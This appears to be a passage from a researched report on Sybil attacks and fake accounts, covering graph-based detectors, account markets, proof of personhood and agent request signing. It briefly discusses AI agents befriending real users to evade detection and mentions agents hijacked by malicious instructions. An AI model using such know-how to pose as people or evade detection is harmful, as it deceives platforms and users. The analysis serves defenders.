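Suppose that a network has 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes, each with ten friends, and that the fakes have only 100 friendships with real people. The real users have 100,000 friendships in all, counting one between two real users once for each of them. A walk among them therefore has a 0.1% chance of crossing to the fakes at each step, and after ten steps it has about a 1% chance of being there. Shared among 1,000 fakes, that makes each fake about a tenth as likely a stopping point as each real user. The gap narrows quickly if the fakes make more real friends:

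| Real friends per fake (of ten) | Chance that a ten-step walk ends among the fakes | A real user's chance compared with a fake's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3% | 1.5 times as high |
| 5 | 9.1% | The same |

Cao and colleagues proved that at most about log n fakes per attack link can outrank real users, if attackers place their links at random and the real users are well connected. They also simulated an attack by 5,000 fakes on a sample of 10,000 real Facebook users. When the fakes had 1,500 attack links, a random real user outranked a random fake only about 70% of the time.

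### Renren and Tuenti

Researchers had tested the early systems only on real networks with simulated fake accounts added. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught and banned. More than 70% of them had no links to other fakes.

The rest did not form the expected clusters either. The largest group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. That is about 155 real friends per fake, whereas SybilLimit's guarantee concerns attackers who have several fakes for each real friend. Every group had more links to real users than internal links. Most links between fakes seemed accidental. The attackers' software sent friend requests to popular accounts, some of which happened to be fake.

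Renren's users accepted only 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. But sending a request took the attacker almost no effort, so a fake account could still collect plenty of friends by sending enough requests.

That haste also made the fakes easy to catch. Yang and colleagues found that a limit of 40 friend requests an hour would identify about 70% of the fakes without flagging any real users in their sample. They then combined simple thresholds on the rate of requests, the share accepted and whether an account's friends knew one another. This caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real users. At that error rate, a network of Renren's size, with 120 million users, would wrongly flag about 600,000 people. Renren put an adjustable version into service in August 2010, and its administrators used it to ban about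 100,000 accounts in six months.

SybilRank did much better at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Before the trial, Tuenti relied on users to report suspicious accounts, and only about 5% of the accounts its 14 reviewers inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues used SybilRank to rank the whole network and had people inspect samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Reviewing those 200,000 would take about 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

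Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. The higher-ranked fakes had befriended many real people. Cao and colleagues did not publish the number of fakes that SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept it confidential. They also set aside very new accounts, since a real newcomer with few friends looks much like a fake. This exclusion leaves a gap in detection, because whitewashers return with new accounts.

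Anyone could join Renren, but Tuenti was invitation-only, so every new fake began with a link to whoever had invited it. Partly as a result, fakes at Tuenti were rarely isolated from one another, which helped SybilRank because it works better when fakes are densely linked.

Later systems tried to detect fake accounts that had befriended real users. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept a stranger's request and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Facebook tested SybilEdge, which uses data on whom a new user tries to befriend and how those people respond. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests. Both systems still depend on real people treating fakes differently from other strangers.

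### Verification as an entry price

Most websites have no data on their customers' friendships, so they need other checks. The ticket seller, for example, can ask each new customer to confirm an email address or enter a code sent to a phone. An attacker has to spend some money or effort to pass either check.

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) measured how much email confirmation raised the price of fake Twitter accounts. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 121,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of 4 cents each. Accounts with a confirmed email address averaged $47 per 1,000, against $30 without one, so the check raised the price by 56%. The check could not raise the price much further because Hotmail addresses sold for about $6 per 1,000.

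Phone checks raised the price of fake accounts. Sellers charged about 10 cents for an ordinary Facebook account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with a verified phone number.

The sellers kept large stocks of accounts. Half of the accounts were more than a month old when sold, and one seller's accounts were typically almost a year old. Buyers valued age because Twitter required stronger evidence to suspend an older account. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought and left unused.

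Thomas and colleagues then helped Twitter to disrupt the market. Each seller's software left patterns in the names it invented, the sign-up steps it followed and how quickly it completed the form. The researchers used these patterns to identify several million accounts. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered, and one seller complained that "all of the stock got suspended".

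Prices barely moved, but the product became much worse. Of 14,067 accounts bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended on delivery. At 4 cents each, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid

price per working account = 4 cents ÷ 0.10 = 40 cents

The purge raised the price per working account tenfold, but most of that increase disappeared within two weeks. By then, 54% of a new batch was already suspended on delivery, so a working account cost about 9 cents. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter would have to catch such accounts as they signed up.

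Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers were getting numbers from free internet phone services, so they no longer had to pay for SIM cards. Other numbers came from India and Indonesia and lasted only a short time, which suggested that people there were receiving the codes for a living. The market price of accounts fell by 30% to 40%, until Google began penalising the phone carriers that abusers used most. Requiring a phone number had not been enough, because abusers could use the cheapest numbers Google would accept.

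### What an account costs now

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of receiving a verification code for more than 500 online services. Its prices come from businesses that rent out phone numbers. Many of these businesses run SIM farms, which are banks of hundreds or thousands of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from research published in *Science* that December.

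| By country | Price | By platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

These are advertised prices. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index gives more weight to phone numbers that sellers have in large supply, so cheap, plentiful numbers pull the averages down. Services that Thomas and colleagues saw advertised in 2013 charged 10 to 25 cents per phone verification, so the price has not risen much since.

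More encouragingly, the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. But attackers can avoid those prices on sites that accept foreign numbers and don't display them. For example, someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and post about American politics without most readers knowing. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display their numbers, so attackers have to buy numbers from the country they want to target. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but showed no such pattern for Facebook or Instagram.

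Platforms also differ in how strictly they check. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. WhatsApp said it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals. SMSPVA, a vendor in the study, objected to the researchers' description of it as a grey-market business and said it operates legally.

A verification code doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and reject virtual numbers, but a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier is hard to distinguish from one used by a real customer.

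Suppose that a ticket reseller wants 1,000 working accounts, uses the better provider and pays for failed attempts too:

cost of 1,000 accounts with US numbers = 1,000 × $0.26 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $289

A reseller who buys four tickets with each account and makes $20 per ticket would earn $80 per account, so four successful accounts would pay for all 1,000. A spammer who earns $0.00001 per message, as in the earlier CAPTCHA example, would have to send far more messages from each account to cover the expense. The table applies the same 90% success rate to the other countries, though nobody has measured it there.

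| Numbers from | 1,000 working accounts | Income needed per account | Messages needed per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $5,478 | $5.48 | 548,000 |
| Australia | $3,600 | $3.60 | 360,000 |
| United States | $289 | $0.29 | 29,000 |
| United Kingdom | $111 | $0.11 | 11,000 |

Even the cheapest of these numbers would probably stop the spammer, since a site should notice an account long before it sends 11,000 messages. The most expensive would hardly deter the ticket reseller, who could cover the cost with 69 successful accounts. The calculation understates costs by leaving out internet addresses and CAPTCHAs, but it also overstates them by assigning the whole cost of a number to one site, when a seller can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

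Governments have begun to restrict the supply of phone numbers. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers had withdrawn Russian numbers by September 2025, although sellers based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A British ban on SIM farms took effect in November 2026, according to *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), a press release about a police operation that led to eight arrests. It is too early to know whether the ban will raise the price of British numbers.

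People can also buy accounts that have passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts that had apparently cleared China's real-name registration, and another offering trusted Google advertising accounts for up to €300. An identity check done only at sign-up can't detect a later sale of the account.

### Deposits, stake and computing work

A site can also ask for a deposit, which makes ready money the scarce thing. Unlike a fee, a deposit costs an honest customer very little if the site gives it back:

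expected yearly cost = deposit × (interest rate + chance of losing it)

At 5% interest, a $10 deposit costs an honest customer who never loses it 50 cents a year in forgone interest. A cheat with a 50% chance of losing it pays $5.50 on average. A phone check costs both of them the same. But wrongly confiscating 1% of honest customers' deposits would add 10 cents to their average cost, and anyone who feared such a mistake might not join.

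Deposits favour the rich partly because the rich can borrow more cheaply. Someone who puts a $10 deposit on a credit card at 30% interest pays $3 a year for the same account, and someone with neither $10 nor a credit card can't join.

Stake is a deposit that also determines how much influence a participant has. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, participants called validators lock up the network's currency and vote on which transactions to record. Each vote counts in proportion to the sum behind it, so a validator who splits $1 million among 1,000 identities has the same influence as before. This removes the reason for a Sybil attack instead of detecting one. It also means giving up one vote per person, since someone who stakes 1,000 times as much money gets 1,000 times the influence. That can be acceptable for a ledger, where large holders lose the most if it fails, but it would not help the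 ticket seller give each fan a fair chance.

Ethereum can confiscate stakes automatically because some offences leave proof. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, the signatures prove the offence. A fake review or a resold ticket leaves no comparable proof, so a person or company has to judge the case, and participants have to trust that judge with their money.

Requiring computing work limits fake accounts because processors and electricity are scarce. In Bitcoin, a participant's influence is proportional to the calculations they can perform, much as influence in Ethereum is proportional to stake. Large operators again have the advantage, because they can buy specialised chips in bulk and run them where electricity is cheap. Work is also a poor punishment, because an attacker whose identity is banned can use the same computer to create another, whereas a site that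 requires a deposit can keep it.

### Which defences relied on slow human labour?

AI agents have little effect on the price of a SIM card or the size of a deposit, but they have more effect on defences that rely on a convincing fake account taking up somebody's time.

The friendship-based systems are the clearest case. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for fakes that attackers make and maintain cheaply, and which therefore can't befriend many real people. An agent could help cheap fakes befriend more real people by writing to each target about a shared interest, replying for weeks and joining conversations with the target's friends. If that raised the share of a fake's friendships that are with real people from one in ten to five in ten, the random walk in the earlier example would no longer distinguish the fake from a real user.

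Renren's detector would have trouble for the same reason. A fake account with a 26% acceptance rate would have to send about 600 requests to gain 155 real friends. It could send five a day and finish in four months without exceeding an hourly limit. An agent could also choose people who knew one another, which would make its circle of friends look more normal. Software could already pace its requests in 2010, but it could not hold a different, believable conversation with each person.

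There is only indirect evidence that attackers are doing this well. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, but that does not show how many real people befriended them. Around 2022, €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to COTSI, so a comment cost 50 times as much as a like, probably in part because somebody had to write it. An AI model can now write one for a small fraction of a cent.

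Manual review also relied on fakes being carelessly made. Tuenti's reviewers compared profile photographs with stated ages, read posts and checked friend lists. Generated photographs and consistent life stories make those checks less useful. Sign-up patterns exposed Twitter's fake accounts because the software that created them filled in a limited set of templates. That method is vulnerable too, since a language model can invent a different name and biography each time. Thomas and colleagues warned that their classifier was not meant to withstand sellers who adapted to it.

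Defenders can also use AI, which could help a company review far more accounts than Tuenti's 14 employees could. But the company still needs some difference between fake and real accounts to look for, and it has to avoid suspending real people who are lonely, new or unusual.

Agents can also undermine an entry price without changing it, by keeping accounts open longer. If a site closes a 29-cent account after one day, the attacker pays 29 cents per day. If an agent posts, replies and shops plausibly enough to keep the account open for a year, the cost falls to less than a tenth of a cent per day.

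## Can proof of personhood anchor agent identity?

Phone checks and deposits make extra accounts more expensive, but an attacker with more money can still get more. Proof of personhood is meant to set a fixed limit instead. If each person can hold only one credential, and every agent must trace back to one, then a reseller with 1,000 agents counts as one customer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, lists two "foundational" controls of this kind. One limits each human principal to one root credential. The other binds each agent to a principal, so that other agents can see when several agents share a principal. The paper's example is an agent that registers many identities and has them praise one another in a shared reputation system. If all the praise traces back to one principal, the system can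 ignore it.

The paper also acknowledges that nobody has the authority to make every agent on the open internet take part. The limit covers only people. Companies can be principals too, and since one person can register several, companies would need separate rules.

### Four ways to catch a second application

Any such scheme has to recognise a person who applies twice, which Douceur considered unrealistic at large scale without a central authority. Designers have tried four main approaches.

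The simplest approach relies on government documents. A state could issue the credentials itself, for example one to each holder of a tax number. Private companies can also verify a passport or driving licence once, often with a live video check, and then issue their own credential. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (Cerezo Sánchez, 2019) proposed using national identity cards and electronic passports to limit how many computers one person could run on a blockchain, without revealing who that person was. These systems inherit any duplicates in the documents, such as the two passports that someone with two nationalities may hold.

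Biometric systems check the body. The best known is World ID, from World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, explains that a device called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns the scan into a code. World issues a credential if the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled. Because each newcomer has to be compared with everybody else, mistakes become more common as the system grows:

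chance of a false match ≈ people enrolled × chance of a false match per comparison

Suppose two different people's codes match once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of newcomers. A stricter definition of a match would reduce these mistakes but let more duplicates through.

In a third approach, existing members vouch for a newcomer. BrightID looks for duplicates by analysing an anonymous map of who is connected to whom, much like the friendship-based systems in the previous section. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that rely on members' judgement in this way, and argues that credentials signed by trusted third parties create no new source of legitimacy. But vouching is hard to extend beyond a close community and, as with SybilRank, a fake account that makes enough real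 friends will pass.

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tested all its members at the same time. Every one to three weeks, they had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, and only one order told a story. This was close to Douceur's simultaneous test, with human attention as the scarce resource instead of computing power. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotal evidence that a few people could manage two accounts at a time and hardly anyone could manage three.

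| Design | Who issues the credential | What they check | What they store | What prevents a second one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A state, or a company that checks its documents | A passport, identity card or tax number | A record that someone has used the document | One credential per document |
| Biometrics (World ID) | World | An iris | A code made from the scan, and the scan itself if the person agrees | Comparison with every earlier code |
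| Social vouching (BrightID) | No central issuer | Links to other members | An anonymous map of the links | Analysis of the map |
| Simultaneous tests (Idena) | No central issuer | Answers to timed puzzles | The account's status and deposit | Everyone takes the test at the same time |

### Proving uniqueness without being tracked

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for what they call a personhood credential, whichever of these checks it relies on. The issuer must give each person at most one, and nobody should be able to use the credential to link a person's activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer combine their records.

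These requirements seem to conflict, but cryptography can satisfy both. One common method works like this:

1. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before and signs the secret without seeing it, as in Friedman and Resnick's carbon-paper envelope.
2. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to make a pseudonym.
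3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym came from a secret the issuer had signed but reveals nothing else about the secret.

pseudonym = hash(secret, site name)

The hash function, like the SHA-256 that Anubis uses, is practically impossible to reverse. The ticket seller would get the same pseudonym every time this person signed up, so it could refuse a second account. Another site would get a different pseudonym, and the two sites could not tell they had the same customer.

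The person's agents could all use the same pseudonym. An auction site could then see that five agents making low offers belonged to one buyer trying to make the seller lose confidence in the price, and it could ban the buyer and all the agents. But someone the agents had cheated could not sue the person behind them using the credential alone, because it doesn't reveal the person's name.

This privacy also limits the effect of a ban, because a cheat banned by the ticket seller can still make one fresh start on every other site. A reputation system shared by many sites, like the one in the Gradient Institute's example, would need each user to keep one pseudonym across all of them, with the loss of privacy that Friedman and Resnick warned about.

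Replacing a lost phone can also let a person escape old bans, if the new phone creates a new secret and therefore new pseudonyms. The issuer could prevent this by storing enough information to restore the old secret, but it would then know more about each person. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that how much an issuer has to store depends on how it handles recovery and revocation.

They also favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person online. The limit then becomes

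accounts per person = issuers the site accepts × accounts allowed per credential

If the ticket seller accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, a reseller could enrol with all five and buy 20 tickets instead of four. That is still far fewer than the reseller could buy with 1,000 accounts.

### The people behind Idena's accounts

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who is using it now. The holder can sell it, lend it, or use it to open an account and hand the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" that would pay people to do this, much as solver services pay people to answer CAPTCHAs.

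Ohlhaver and colleagues found that no bots managed to create accounts on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the deposit, which closed the account, and a buyer could never be sure that the seller hadn't kept a copy of the key.

Operators avoided this problem by controlling accounts from the start. They recruited people to take the tests, kept the keys, collected the rewards and paid the recruits in local currency. In December 2020, one operator in Russia told Idena's team about recruiting more than 500 people.

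The rewards made this very profitable. An account typically earned $14 per session for about 15 minutes' work, while the median wage was roughly $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator who paid the Russian wage would have kept

$14 − ($2.18 ÷ 4) ≈ $13.45

Idena displayed warnings during the tests, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it began letting members formally delegate their accounts to a pool, hoping to make the pools visible and let members keep their keys. This also made large pools cheaper to run, because an operator could now use one computer for the whole pool instead of one for each account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

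Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All 31 showed signs that the operator still had the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once. Payments between the pools suggested that only 23 parties ran all 31.

| In May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 largest operators | About 40% | About 48% |
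| The three largest of these | About 19% | About 24% |

These figures come from public transactions, which don't record what the operators had promised, so some members may have handed over their keys willingly. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its currency, but these ties give little reason to doubt the findings, which are very unfavourable to Idena.

Idena protected its voting by giving each pool only one vote. Large pools held 61% of accounts but about 2.4% of votes. This worked because operators had a financial reason to register their pools, whereas a ticket reseller would have good reason to keep a pool secret.

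Even so, renting people's credentials costs far more than renting phone numbers. Suppose the ticket seller requires a personhood credential and the reseller pays each holder $14. A thousand accounts would then cost $14,000 instead of $289. At $80 per successful account, the reseller would need 175 successes to cover the cost, up from four. The ticket seller could also ban those 1,000 people permanently, so the reseller would have to keep finding new ones.

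### Repeated tests of live effort

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose making identities expensive to keep as well as to create. Their system divides time into windows. To stay active, an identity must solve at least one new challenge in each window, within a deadline of seconds. Each challenge belongs to one identity and one window, so nobody can prepare answers in advance or reuse them. If software can't solve the challenges, then

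active identities ≤ people available × challenges each person can solve per window

An attacker who wants twice as many identities therefore needs twice as much human effort. But the proof assumes only that each person can solve a limited number of challenges per window, and that limit could be high. If a challenge takes ten seconds and the window lasts a day, one person working an eight-hour shift could keep 2,880 identities active. At one cent per solution, 1,000 identities would cost $10 a day. Idena kept the number per person close to one by testing everyone in the same two minutes.

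The other assumption is that software almost always fails. Maleki and colleagues tested four types of challenge on 30 people and several publicly available AI models, which they did not name.

| Challenge | People who passed | Average time for people | AI models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 seconds | 12% |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 11.8 seconds | 18% |
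| Respond by voice or movement | 100% | 8.1 seconds | About 0% |
| Follow or select moving targets | 95% | 14.5 seconds | About 0% |

The percentages are shares of attempts. These results probably overstate how hard the challenges are for AI, because the models used their standard interfaces and had no training for the tasks. They were built to process images and text, so their near-zero scores on the last two types of challenge may reflect missing tools more than difficulty. An attacker could add a speech synthesiser or an ordinary program that tracks moving objects.

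Many of the other failures happened because the models were too slow. They took about 18 seconds on the images and 22 on the reasoning problems. Halligan, a 2025 CAPTCHA solver, took about 11 seconds for a typical answer.

Even the measured scores could be high enough for an attacker. An identity needs only one success per window, so if the site allowed ten attempts, a model that passed 18% of the time would succeed with probability

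1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%

Maleki and colleagues call their results illustrative and accept that designers would have to replace challenges as AI improves. CAPTCHAs had to be replaced for the same reason, and under this scheme honest users would take a test every day instead of once. Even a challenge that AI could never solve would show only that some person had answered it. The researchers account for attackers who hire people to answer challenges, and claim only that an attacker's costs will rise with the number of identities.

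### Lending a World ID to an agent

World began linking agents to verified people in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets people delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique person backs it without identifying that person. AgentKit works with x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment system for agents. Several agents can share one person's World ID, according to Cryptometer's *World Network Introduces AI Toolkit Built Around World ID Verification*, so a site could give each person a single allowance that covers all their agents.

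Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, observed that a company founded to protect people from bots was now helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". This lending could go wrong as it did at Idena, because someone who can authorise their own assistant can probably authorise a stranger's agent too, and the site would receive a valid proof either way. An operator could then collect delegations from many people, although each delegation would still add only one person's allowance.

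Few people have a World ID to lend. According to ForkLog, World claimed nearly 18 million verified users in March, about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the company had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

World has since tried to reach more of them. It raised $52.5 million in July (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). In October it launched tools for banks that include agent verification (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, but people still have to visit an Orb for the strongest proof (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). These figures don't show how many agents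 carry a World ID or how many sites request one.

### Exclusion, surveillance, coercion and the power of issuers

Every proof-of-personhood design excludes some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Manual labour can wear away fingerprints, and failed biometric checks in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept people from food rations they were entitled to. Vouching works badly for people with few connections.

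Supporters reply that sites could accept several kinds of proof and require proof only for extra features. Adler and colleagues add that a personhood credential might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity. These replies are convincing for an optional forum badge but weaker for the ticket seller, because the reseller would buy any tickets it sold without requiring a credential.

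The cryptography partly addresses the surveillance objection by keeping the credential from linking a person's accounts. But sites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask for a passport photograph and falsely claim that the credential requires it.

A larger worry is that the checks will spread. DiResta points to the US Social Security number, which began in 1936 as a way to track pension records. Federal agencies, the tax authority and banks adopted it over the next few decades, although the card said it was not for identification. In DiResta's survey with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of Americans said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% said they would for social media.

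Coercion is harder to address. One pool operator in Egypt shared a video of children taking Idena's tests, and Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had paid the children or they thought it was a game. Adler and colleagues recommend credentials that expire, so that the original holder has to return from time to time. Expiry helps against theft, but Idena required people to return every few weeks, and the operators brought the same people back.

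Issuers have power over both users and sites. They could refuse credentials to dissidents or issue extra ones to themselves, which the privacy protections would make hard for outsiders to notice. Even an honest issuer can have lax standards. In audio leaked in 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted that it had verified only about 1 million of its roughly 9 million "Human IDs" as human.

Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, open-source software and competition between issuers. Competition lets people switch to another issuer, but it can also help attackers, who need only find the least careful issuer that a site accepts.

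## What do today's agent-identity schemes prove?

A personhood credential can show that an agent acts for a person, but a site may also want to know which company's agent is sending a request. The main scheme for this is Web Bot Auth, in which the company signs its agents' requests with a cryptographic key.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it, while anyone can use the public key to check them. The current version comes from Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Suppose that a company with the domain assistant.example sends an agent to the ticket seller:

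1. The company publishes its public key at a fixed address on its domain, in a file known as a key directory.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign chosen parts of its request, along with the signature's start and expiry times.
3. A header in the request tells the ticket seller where to find the key directory.
4. The ticket seller fetches the public key, then checks that the signature matches and has not expired. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

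A simplified request might look like this:

| Line | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | GET /concerts/42 | Asks for a page |
| Host | tickets.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | assistant.example | Gives the location of the key directory |
| Signature-Input | Covers Host and Signature-Agent; created 12:00; expires 12:01; key ba3e64 | Lists what the agent signed, when, and with which key |
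| Signature | abc… | The signature itself |

This signature covers the site's name but not the page. Anyone who got a copy could attach it to a request for any other page on the ticket seller's site until 12:01. The agent can prevent this by signing the page's address too, but the draft does not require it to sign the address or the body of a request, which would hold the details of a ticket order. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare does not check for reused signatures and suggests a limit of about a minute.

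An operator can change its keys without losing its record, because sites identify it by the address of its key directory, not by the key. But a stolen key can keep working after the operator deletes it from the directory, because each site accepts the key until the site's own copy of the directory expires. With the draft's sample directory, that could take a day.

### Who signs, and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. In July it began accepting signatures from known bots and, on the same day, opened a trial that let websites charge AI crawlers for access, which depends on knowing who operates each crawler. In August it added a category for agents that act for individual users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that these "signed agents" must follow Cloudflare's policy and that the platform they run on must sign their requests.

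OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for signed requests. Google published guidance on checking its agent's signatures in May 2026, but it calls the system experimental and signs only some requests. It still advises sites to rely mainly on internet addresses and to treat signatures as extra evidence.

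The standard is behind schedule. The IETF gave its working group until April 2026 to submit the main specifications for approval, but the group adopted its first draft only on September 1. That draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Details of the protocol have already changed while it was in use, and some agents still send the header that names the key directory in an older format.

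Other parts of the IETF are working on related problems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identity as a recurring theme of its San Francisco meeting, where one session dealt with tracing what agents do on other people's behalf.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that whoever signed those parts of the request had the private key matching a public key in the directory the request named. If the directory is at the fixed address, whoever controls the domain vouches for the key. This makes it hard to pose as a known agent just by copying its name, as bots did in October's login attack.

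Meunier and Major are explicit that a signature does not show who operates an agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. In Reyzelman's *Intent, Not Identity* (2026), the comparison is with a visitor at the door: knowing who is knocking doesn't settle whether to let them in. The ticket seller would still not know several things about a signed visitor:

- Its intentions. A ticket reseller can sign requests just as easily as an honest assistant company.
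- Which AI model is running. The operator can switch models without changing its signature, and an agent that someone has hijacked with malicious instructions signs as before.
- Who the users are, or how many there are. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, because sites could use the keys to track them.
- Which other domains the operator controls.

Careless checking can weaken even the protection against impersonation. Suppose a site stores keys without recording which domain each came from. An attacker could visit under its own domain so that the site stores its key, then sign a request with that key while naming another company's domain. The site would recognize the key and attribute the request to the other company, which would have no way to notice. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

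A signature that covers a whole operator doesn't help a site ban one bad user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) attributes this problem to intermediaries that hide the users behind them. One response is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). But a banned user could open another account with the same operator, so the ID is only as hard to replace as the operator's accounts. If the operator asked only for a phone code, a replacement might cost about 29 cents, the price calculated earlier for an account with a US number.

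### The price of another domain

Meunier and Major say Web Bot Auth is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. The protocol does not try to stop whitewashing, and they acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another.

The cost of whitewashing therefore depends on the cost of an address. Suppose that registering a domain costs $10 and that a site bans every cheat it sees. If the next round is again worth 0.9 times as much as this one, the earlier formula gives

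largest gain that a ban deters = 0.9 × $10 = $9

That might stop someone who posts spam comments, but not a reseller who makes $80 from four tickets and could afford a new domain for every order. If the site caught only half of the cheats, the limit would fall to $4.50.

In practice, an identity can cost far less than a domain. Web Bot Auth treats each subdomain as a separate identity, so one.assistant.example and two.assistant.example could have unrelated records. The owner of a domain can usually create subdomains for nothing. An operator that made 1,000 of them would pay

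cost per identity = $10 ÷ 1,000 = $0.01

The draft also lets a request point to a key file elsewhere on a website, and each file's address counts as a separate identity. Meunier and Major did close one similar loophole by requiring sites to ignore anything after a question mark in the address. Otherwise, an operator could create endless identities from a single file.

A site can respond by treating all the addresses under one registered domain as a single identity. This raises the price of a new identity back to $10, but it can be unfair. Many hosting companies give each customer a subdomain or a page under the company's own domain, so one customer's misconduct would count against all the others. Bot management has the same problem when users share an IP address.

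A ten-dollar domain still costs about 35 times as much as a phone-verified account. But the ticket seller can't limit each domain to four tickets, as it can with accounts, because an honest assistant company needs to buy for thousands of fans through one domain. Without that limit, a reseller could register a domain, present itself as a small assistant company and claim that each order came from a different fan.

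The ticket seller could instead restrict new domains, for example by treating them like unsigned visitors until they build up a record. Cloudflare already requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. These steps require time and paperwork on top of the price of a domain, but an operator can register many domains in advance and let them age, as sellers of fake Twitter accounts did with their stock.

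A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds registries for finding agents and a standard card that describes each signing agent. The card would give sites more to check, but a dishonest operator could put false information on it.

### Permissions, payment cards and registries

Other schemes tie an agent to something besides a domain, such as a permission that the user signs and the agent carries. The fan might give an assistant until Friday to buy up to two tickets for one concert, for at most $200 in total. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should show they are acting on a user's behalf instead of logging in as the user.

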